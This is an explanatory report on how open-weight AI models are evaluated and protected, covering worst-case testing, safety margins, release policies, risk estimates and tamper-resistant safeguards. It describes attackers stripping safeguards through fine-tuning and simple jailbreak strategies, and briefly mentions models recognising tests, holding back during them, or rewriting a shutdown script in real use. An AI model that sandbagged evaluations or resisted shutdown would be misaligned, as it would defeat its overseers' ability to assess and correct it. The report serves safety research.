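In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers designed most existing tests for hosted models, so these tests miss risks specific to published weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning testing suited to those additional risks. Of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four criteria, and most met none.

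The review covers only what developers disclose, so some may have tested more than they reported. Casper also co-wrote the review, the March paper and the 2025 experiments on unlearning, so much of the case for testing altered models comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Still, cost is a poor excuse for skipping a basic test, since Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama models by fine-tuning on just 51 examples, and their software is free.

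### What worst-case testing can miss

A worst-case test also gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, although a higher one than a test of the unmodified model. Wallace and colleagues looked for signs that more effort would improve the model's results further. In the cybersecurity tests, they tried training the model on successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points.

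The true limit may be near when several methods all stop at about the same level, but one team chose all these methods and listed several reasons it might have fallen short. Its training dataset was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its tools were basic, and other researchers had obtained better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. The team also had not tried to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

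Attackers may put in more effort than the testers did. A government could spend far more than the budget OpenAI assumed. Many hobbyists together could also put in more hours than the testers. Ten testers working full time for eight weeks put in about 3,200 hours, while 10,000 hobbyists who each spend ten hours on a model put in 100,000. The hobbyists can also continue for years after the developer's tests have ended.

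Testers cannot try every attack in advance. Casper and colleagues note that a single tampering attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But each attack has many settings, such as the training examples, the step size and the number of steps, and a safeguard that withstands one combination may fail against another. Five settings with ten choices each give 100,000 combinations, and testing them all at $20 each would cost $2 million for one kind of attack on one model.

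A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed that behaviour, but a language model might learn it in training without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. If a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer's lower bound on those abilities would be too low.

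Fine-tuning can partly correct for models that hold back during tests. If testers reward a model for succeeding at a dangerous task, they may train away its tendency to hold back along with its refusals. This works less well for tasks that nobody can score reliably, and it doesn't help much with tests of what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. For example, a model that leaves its shutdown script alone in a test may still rewrite it in real use.

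Even an accurate test score may be a poor predictor of real harm. Most of the biology tests that OpenAI used measure individual steps, such as spotting an error in a written procedure. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Evaluators can measure the model's effect more directly with an uplift trial, which compares how far one group gets with the model and another gets without it. These trials take longer and cost more than automated tests, and participants work on harmless substitutes for the real task.

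These limits matter less when a model scores far below a dangerous level. The 2025 models that scored zero in simulated networks would have had to improve enormously to carry out a serious attack alone, so a moderate error in the test would not have changed the conclusion. Such an error matters more as models get closer to a dangerous level. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", and that more investment would not solve this in the foreseeable future.

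Anthropic ran into the problem the same month. Zhang reports that after extensive evaluation, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, could help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could still restrict access later, but a developer planning to publish the weights would have had to resolve that uncertainty before release.

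## How large should the safety margin be?

Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer that publishes weights has to stop some way short of the red line, which is an outcome or degree of risk that the developer or a regulator has declared unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between the model's assessed risk and the red line.

Structural engineers can look up a factor of safety for a metal part because their field has decades of experience with which parts held and which broke. AI developers have no such experience to draw on. Most existing rules for AI models call for a safety margin but leave its size to the developer.

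### What the margin has to cover

Part of the margin allows for mistakes in the assessment. Testers may not have drawn out everything the model could do at the time, and their results vary by chance because they can use only so many questions and volunteers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to judge such a result. A developer can check whether the average estimate is below its limit, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is.

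Suppose a developer will accept an uplift of at most 10 percentage points in how often people succeed at a dangerous task. A trial finds an uplift of 7 points, but the confidence interval runs from 3 to 11, so the true uplift could exceed the limit. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley recommend testing a larger sample when the interval overlaps the limit.

The margin also has to allow for the loss of safeguards. Raman and colleagues argue that some limits should be set without regard to safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them or reverse them by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want developers to report a wider range of possible risk for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the risk that remains after release depends on how well the model's safety training survives further training, which nobody can predict precisely.

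The rest of the margin covers changes after release. Even if a model's weights never change, it can become more useful to an attacker when someone connects it to better software or can afford to run it for longer. Fine-tuning can add further abilities.

### How much models improve after release

A small amount of work can make a released model considerably more capable. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion weights published by Alibaba, on practice hacking challenges. They raised its score by more than 40% relative to its starting score with eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip, which costs tens of dollars to rent for that long. They used no stronger model and no outside information.

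The team measured the gain on only 36 challenges, all from a competition for high school students, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. The team also found diminishing returns from giving the model more attempts or more steps per attempt. Still, a developer that had tested the model once and left a 20% margin would have lost the whole margin within a day.

Attackers can also get more from a model without changing its weights, by letting it work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute tested this with up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Evaluators usually stop a model after it has processed a fixed number of tokens. The researchers raised that limit to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual number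 on most of the tests, and let the models submit repeated answers.

Scores in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics kept rising well past the usual budgets, while some other tests showed weaker gains. Newer models generally reached higher scores with the large budgets and solved harder tasks. A test with a fixed, modest budget can therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. In one of the two test conditions, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. A real attacker may not always have that information, although someone trying to break into a computer usually knows whether the attempt worked.

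All the models in that study were hosted, but anyone with enough computing power can also run an open-weight model for longer. Cost limits how many people do so. If the price of computing halved every year, an attacker with a fixed budget could run a model for 16 times as long after four years (2⁴ = 16). An amateur could then get results from the same weights that only a wealthy group could have afforded at release.

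A developer can prepare for cheaper computing by reporting a model's score at many budgets instead of one, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Scores at the highest budgets show what a rich attacker could do now and give a rough idea of what others will be able to do once computing is cheaper. The developer still has to guess how fast prices will fall, but not how much the extra computing will help attackers.

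Better training methods are harder to anticipate. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of such methods in about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They grouped the models by the amount of computing used in initial training and estimated the score that only the best 2% in each group exceeded. If developers kept finding better ways to refine models after initial training, this ceiling would rise over time for the same amount of computing.

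On four of the six tests, the ceiling stayed roughly stable from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, mainly among models that had used the most computing. For models with 13 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues estimated that between the start and end of the data, the ceiling rose from 3% to 94% in competition mathematics and from 15% to 52% on a broad test of knowledge.

The owner of an old model can gain less than the figures by size suggest, because developers trained many of the newer small models on far more data from the start, and nobody can reproduce that cheaply by fine-tuning an old one. If dangerous abilities show the same contrast between subjects, a model that lacks factual knowledge may stay limited for longer than one that lacks problem-solving skill. That would be mildly reassuring about biology and less so about cybersecurity. This is only an inference,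 since none of the six tests measured anything dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training method could raise the ceiling in any subject.

None of these studies followed one published model for several years and recorded how its dangerous abilities grew. Developers still lack this measurement, which would help them most, so any yearly rate used in a calculation is an assumption.

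### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the red line is at 100 on a scale of dangerous capability. The developer removes the model's safeguards, tests it and measures 70. It adds 8 points for abilities the testers may have missed and 6 for statistical uncertainty, so it treats the model as if it had scored 84, which is 16 points below the red line.

After release, new fine-tuning methods, better tools and cheaper computing add 6 points a year to what an attacker can get from the model. Meanwhile society's defences improve. Software companies patch flaws faster, for instance, and firms that make DNA to order screen their customers more carefully. It then takes a more capable model to do the same harm, so the red line rises by 2 points a year. The gap shrinks by 4 points a year:

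(100 − 70 − 8 − 6) / (6 − 2) = 16 / 4 = 4 years

The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The margin lasts two years if later methods add 10 points a year instead of 6, or if the testers missed 16 points of capability instead of 8. It never runs out if defences improve as fast as the model does. A developer should calculate a range and be suspicious of any single figure.

The same arithmetic can show how large a margin to leave:

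margin = missed capability + uncertainty + (yearly gain − yearly improvement in defences) × years

To stay below the red line for ten years, the developer needs a margin of 8 + 6 + 4 × 10 = 54 points, so it should not publish a model that scores above 46. A company that hosts the same model and reassesses it every year needs a margin that lasts only until the next assessment. That takes 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 points, so the company could launch the model at a score of 82.

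A company that hosts its model can use a smaller safety margin because it can still act if next year's assessment shows that the model is about to reach the red line. The developer of a published model has to choose a margin on release day that covers every year in which people might use the model.

It is unclear how many years the safety margin must cover, because weights do not wear out. In practice, an old model stops mattering much once a more dangerous one is freely available. A developer could plan for a shorter period for this reason, but it would then be relying on someone else to release a more dangerous model.

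The example also makes the scale look more reliable than any real one. The red line divided by the measured score is 100/70, or about 1.43, close to the factor of 1.4 that NASA uses for metal structures. But NASA's ratio compares two forces, while a model that scores 70 on a test does not necessarily pose 70% of the danger of one that scores 100. Progress also may not come at a steady 6 points a year, since one new technique could use up all 16 points in a month.

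### What the existing rules require

The European Union has the most explicit requirement. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and developers that sign must set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin when they apply them.

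The margin has to suit the risk and allow for three uncertainties. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have failed to draw out its full ability, and people may get around or switch off its safeguards. The worked example allows for much the same uncertainties, but the code does not specify the size of the margin in points, as a percentage or in years.

If a model's risk turns out to be unacceptable, the code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. Those remedies help little once the weights are public, so the safety of an open-weight model depends mainly on the safety margin, whose size the developer chooses.

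DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which introduced separate approval for open release, also sorts each new model into one of three tiers. The company compares the model with two reference groups, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that their developers host. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
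|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | A safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the leading hosted ones | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Analysis showing a sufficient margin below the red line, a written internal record, and the committee's approval |

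DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be L1 in biology and L3 in cybersecurity. Since the weights come as a single file, the highest tier presumably applies to all of them.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open-sourced"; Cheng, 2026) is the fullest press account of the 12-page summary. It reports that at L2, DeepSeek gives priority to protective measures that will still work after release. For each risk, the company records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the new model adds to the risk, and how much risk has accumulated overall. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of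 the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

DeepSeek's rule is stricter than most developers' because it requires a written margin, but it has three gaps. First, it does not specify how large the margin must be, and Cheng describes measuring it as an unsolved problem for the whole industry. Second, the explicit requirement applies only at L3, although L2 models can also improve after release. Third, the record is internal, so outsiders may not see the margin itself, although DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons with each model. The committee that approves releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and inviting outside experts is optional.

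DeepSeek's assessment covers whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, and whether protective measures reduce the risk enough. Tendencies should count for less when the company plans to publish the weights, because other people can then change the model's behavior by fine-tuning it. A model that could deceive people but rarely does is safer than one that often does, but only as long as nobody fine-tunes it to deceive.

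Tse and colleagues set their thresholds by weighing four dimensions. *Deployment environment* means where and how people will use the model. *Threat source* means who or what might cause harm, from a criminal to a badly connected piece of software. *Enabling capability* is the most a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, and *societal resilience* is how well society can withstand the harm and recover. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the environment, the threat sources and the capability exceeds what society can absorb.

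The result places a model in one of three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model counts as green only if its risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should cross each threshold at a lower capability level than a hosted one because more kinds of people can use it in more kinds of settings, but they do not say how much lower.

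Other rules tend to neglect societal resilience, the dimension that corresponds to the rising red line in the worked example. Tse and colleagues note that the same model may be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. This is awkward to apply to open weights, because a published model reaches both kinds of society on the same day. A developer in a country with good hospitals and well-defended networks could easily overestimate what the rest of the world can absorb.

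Tse and colleagues also prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each dimension. This suits a subject with so few reliable measurements, but it makes the threshold hard to check, because two careful teams could follow this advice and put the same model in different zones. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

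Only Raman and colleagues offer anything close to a number. They recommend staying well below the level of a human expert, especially for models intended for open release, and give as an example a threshold "at halfway to human expert levels". They chose this figure out of caution, not from data. Applying it also requires choosing a starting point. If novices score 20% on a test and experts score 60%, halfway from novice to expert is 40%, while halfway from zero to expert is 30%.

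A rule that applied the halfway mark to each test separately would have blocked the release of gpt-oss, because OpenAI's fine-tuned version beat human experts on one set of biology questions. That version did worse than experts on another test, so the result would depend on which test the rule used.

| Source of the rule | What it requires or recommends | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A margin that allows for later gains, missed abilities and failed safeguards | No |
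| DeepSeek | A recorded margin below the red line for L3 models | No |
| Tse and colleagues | Lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones | No |
| Raman and colleagues | Thresholds well below human expert level | Halfway to expert level, as an example |

### Marginal risk or an absolute limit?

A developer can measure a model against a fixed red line, or measure its marginal risk by comparing it with the models and tools people can already get.

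The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is that if ten equally capable models are already in circulation, withholding an eleventh protects almost nobody, since an attacker will download one of the others. Honest users, meanwhile, lose whatever the eleventh would have done better. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning where a new model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to obtain, but they add that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

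An absolute limit, by contrast, does not change when a competitor releases a model. Raman and colleagues call reliance on comparisons between successive open releases a "slippery slope". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and nobody can withdraw it to lower the baseline again. They fear that risk could grow exponentially even if each developer carefully compares its model with the last.

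Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70, the red line is 100, and everyone agrees that a 5% increase is too small to matter. If each new release scores 5% higher than the last, the seventh scores about 98.5 (70 × 1.05⁷) and the eighth crosses the line at about 103. With a release every three months, this takes two years. If each release came from a different developer, all eight could truthfully report that they had added very little.

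Wallace and colleagues warned of such a series when they assessed gpt-oss, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the total periodically.

The baseline is moving quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In August, British and American government evaluators found that another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2, which was about two months old. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

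This matters for DeepSeek's tiers because both reference groups change over time. A model slightly stronger than GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity but weaker than Kimi K3 would have belonged in L2 in July and in L1 by the end of August, though the model had not changed. It would have avoided the red-line analysis and the committee because another company had published a stronger model. The three tiers alone would not catch this problem, but DeepSeek could catch it by acting on its record of accumulated risk.

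An absolute limit works only if all developers keep to it, because a single company that ignores it can release a model above the limit to everyone. After that, the other developers' compliance does little to make anyone safer, and they may lose customers to the company that broke the limit.

The two standards are more compatible than this dispute suggests. An absolute limit matters most for the first model that would cross it, because that release causes most of the added danger. Below the limit, a marginal comparison is a sensible way to decide how much testing a release needs. Developers can also keep the baseline from drifting by comparing every model with a fixed point, such as what people could do with an internet search and no AI, as many uplift trials do. In the example above, each release shows a 5% increase over the previous model, but the seventh shows a 41% increase over the original.

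Once one developer's model has crossed the limit, a second model at the same level still adds some risk. It may run on cheaper hardware or do well at tasks where the first one fails. The second model's developer needs to show that it has no such advantages, which is harder than showing that the two models have similar average scores.

### How many deaths would one capability level cause?

A red line eventually has to refer to harm in the world, and few people have tried to estimate that harm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated it for biological weapons soon after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models with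 that ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

The estimate is an average over many possible futures, in most of which nothing happens. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. The increase would have to be about 0.33% for pandemics of that size alone to produce 100,000. He also mentions the small possibility of something much deadlier than COVID-19, or of one attack inspiring others, which could account for the remainder.

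He compares this future with one in which nobody publishes such weights and hosted models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. He also assumes that defences stay roughly as they are. Much better screening of DNA orders, he says, could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. He is most uncertain about how many people would both want to cause a pandemic and be at least slightly competent. He calls the estimate very uncertain but, as far as he knows, similar to those of relevant experts.

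For comparison, the US limits each rocket launch to 0.0001 expected casualties among the public. A thousand launches a year at that limit would produce 0.1 expected casualties. Greenblatt's figure is a million times larger than that. Even if he overestimated the deaths a thousandfold, the risk from such a release would still far exceed what regulators allow for rockets.

Greenblatt nevertheless decided not to campaign against releasing models at this level, because he thinks open weights slightly reduce the chance of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects them to help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do. A small reduction in a risk of that size could save more people than the release would kill. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits are as large as the cost of the deaths, which he puts at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year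 by valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. He does not advocate release either, because many people would die and the reduction in takeover risk is uncertain.

He thinks open release would probably start to do more harm than good once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He would also see less benefit in open weights if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their hosted models.

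Readers challenged both halves of the calculation. One argued that Greenblatt overestimated the benefit, because safety researchers mostly work with small open models and had barely used the largest ones, so developers could publish the small models and withhold the large ones with little loss to research. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models with 70 billion weights and would probably move to larger ones, but he agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. This objection seems the most damaging to his conclusion, because releasing only small models would keep most of the benefit at a fraction of the risk.

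One reader questioned the number of deaths, pointing out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt said that he had allowed for this and that very few competent attempts would be enough to produce his figure. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low. Others raised harms the estimate leaves out, such as worse political decisions after a pandemic, or a state like North Korea adapting a model it could not have built. Another found it suspicious that leading AI companies, which profit from closed models, so often describe open ones as a threat.

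The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent tests. If that held for biology, open-weight models comparable to Claude Opus 4 have been available since about the middle of 2026. No AI-assisted pandemic has followed, but this is weak evidence against Greenblatt's estimate, because a yearly chance of 0.33% would still leave about a 98% chance of five years without one (0.9967⁵ ≈ 0.98).

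## Which safeguards survive when users change the model?

A developer whose model comes too close to the red line can keep it closed, or make it less dangerous and then publish it. The second option helps only if the change lasts. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make undoing them burdensome. A fair way to compare safeguards is therefore by how much computing, data and expertise an attacker needs to undo them.

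Only one attacker has to pay to undo a safeguard, because others can download the modified model. If undoing it costs $10,000 and 10,000 people use the modified model, the cost is $1 per user.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Most safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training text, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

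In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted to keep out knowledge that bears on biological weapons, and they used published facts about subjects such as virology as a fairly harmless substitute for it.

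The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for technical terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. If a document contained at least two of these terms, a small language model judged whether it was really about the unwanted subjects. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

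The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice biology test. A model can beat chance on such a test without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version, where random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about as low as chance. The team saw no overall decline in the models' common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

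The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the removed subjects, over about 10,000 steps. Their scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the removed knowledge, which matters to companies that adapt a model for harmless purposes.

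Filtering failed to protect the models when the researchers put the information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a passage summarising a scientific paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, stopped models from using such passages. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The team argued at the time that this added little danger, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it.

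Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes. When other teams filtered out toxic text, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be offensive or comply with a harmful request. They also tried teaching the model false facts about the removed subjects, but this had no clear benefit and often increased its scores.

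### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper was more cautious and acknowledged that 305 million tokens of further training is not very much. That is only about 0.06% of each model's original training data. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost.

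A year later, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing, and concluded that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the run left the model well short of the unfiltered one. But even if full recovery took ten times as much training, it would cost only about $500.

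The data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology test and documents they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone assembling truly dangerous material might need even rarer expertise. How long filtering keeps working may therefore depend mostly on how hard the removed material is to find.

For some models, the data to filter out is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at viral proteins but left their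 performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, then restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the team's prices, this cost at most about $1.50 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 for 650 million and $79 for 3 billion. It is encouraging that the cost rises with model size. If it kept growing in proportion, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost about $26,000, which would deter a casual user but not an organised group. This is a crude extrapolation from small, specialised models.

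O'Brien (2026), who led the 2025 study, now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture". The argument that users could read the passage themselves made sense for the chatbots of 2025, which added little to a search engine. O'Brien already knew how to code, but by autumn 2026 was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock. A model that can read a source and then do the work is useful even to someone who could have read the source without help.

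Filtering has also had mixed results in commercial models. OpenAI removed some biology from the training data of gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. In October 2026, Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot AI had weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4.

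InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) ("So as not to arm hackers") adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used later in training. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, which was better than its predecessor but below the 90.5% scored by a version without these measures. An attacker would need to recover 9.5 percentage points to restore the full ability.

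### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

If a developer discovers a problem in a finished model, filtering the training data would require training the model again. Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from the finished model. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the developer reverses the usual training step on forbidden text, replacing the weights θ with θ + η∇L(θ) so that the error L grows. Other methods disrupt the model's internal representation of a subject and are meant to leave everything else unchanged.

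Unlearning rarely lasts when users alter the model. In experiments by Che and colleagues, altering a model brought back most of the biology it had supposedly unlearned. Earlier research cited by O'Brien and colleagues suggests this happens because fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour around abilities that remain in the weights, and a little more fine-tuning can remove it.

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the weights for an attack. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how much of the forbidden ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that less comes back next time. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

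L_useful(θ) − λ × L_forbidden(A(θ))

A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, and λ is the importance the developer gives to resistance. The first term keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. The second favours weights that still produce errors on the forbidden subject after the attack.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented a tamper-resistance method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams later tested the method and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

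Some attackers don't need fine-tuning at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried simple, well-known strategies that nobody had systematically tested against recent defences. These strategies raised the success rate on harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences were designed for attackers who would have to teach the model something harmful, but it had already learned a good deal of harmful material in its original training.

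Unlearning appears to work much better during the original training than after it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them.

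To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared their method with filtering alone, unlearning after training, and hiding individual medical words, which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The table gives the results for the largest models. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers before any attack.

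| Method | Fine-tuning needed to undo it (tokens) | Compared with filtering documents | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Hiding individual words | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20× | 4.09 | 0.59 |

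Before the attack, the model that had undergone unlearning after training scored lowest on tests of medical knowledge, but that knowledge was among the easiest to restore. A developer that judged these safeguards by those scores alone would have picked the wrong one.

The advantage of gradient ascent during training over filtering also grew with model size, from about three times the resistance in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest. The protection was still weak in absolute terms, since two million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 books, and 0.01% of the largest model's training data.

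The attack in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* used far more text without fully succeeding, but that result is hard to compare with Glarou and Jaggi's. *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to test questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, and a model may get better at that partly by picking up the style. When the attack ended, Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model still did worse on medical questions than the model protected only by filtering.

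### Leaving a module out of the release

With filtering, a developer must either choose one version of the model for everybody or pay for a separate training run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model once and remove selected abilities afterwards. The method adds a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module.

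A layer's output is the sum of what the core and the active modules produce:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if its module is active and 0 if not. A user of a hosted model might switch a module back on if the provider let them change m. In an open release, the developer can delete the module from the file, so there is nothing to switch on.

The team tested this method on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject, and the model kept its other abilities. Producing five versions of the model this way took a fifth of the training that separate filtered models would have needed. The method also performed much like filtering in tests on models with up to 5 billion weights. It did far better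 than filtering when developers had labelled only some of the sensitive text, which is a realistic problem with this much data.

The method resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did and better than unlearning. But the attack used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary, and that a better-equipped one should be able to recover part of the ability.

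Unlike filtering, modules let a developer publish the core and offer the full model to trusted customers as a hosted service. The developer can also publish the missing module later if defences improve. Until then, it has to guard the module closely, because if a thief leaked it, anyone could restore the ability in a published copy without any training.

### Weights that run only with permission

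A developer could also publish weights in a form that users can run but cannot read. The main technology for this is the hardware enclave, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as a way to protect weights from intruders. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor with secret keys fused into the chip. The chip encrypts whatever leaves the processor, and other programs on the same computer can't read what is inside the enclave. Before using an enclave, a remote user can check that it is genuine and running the expected code.

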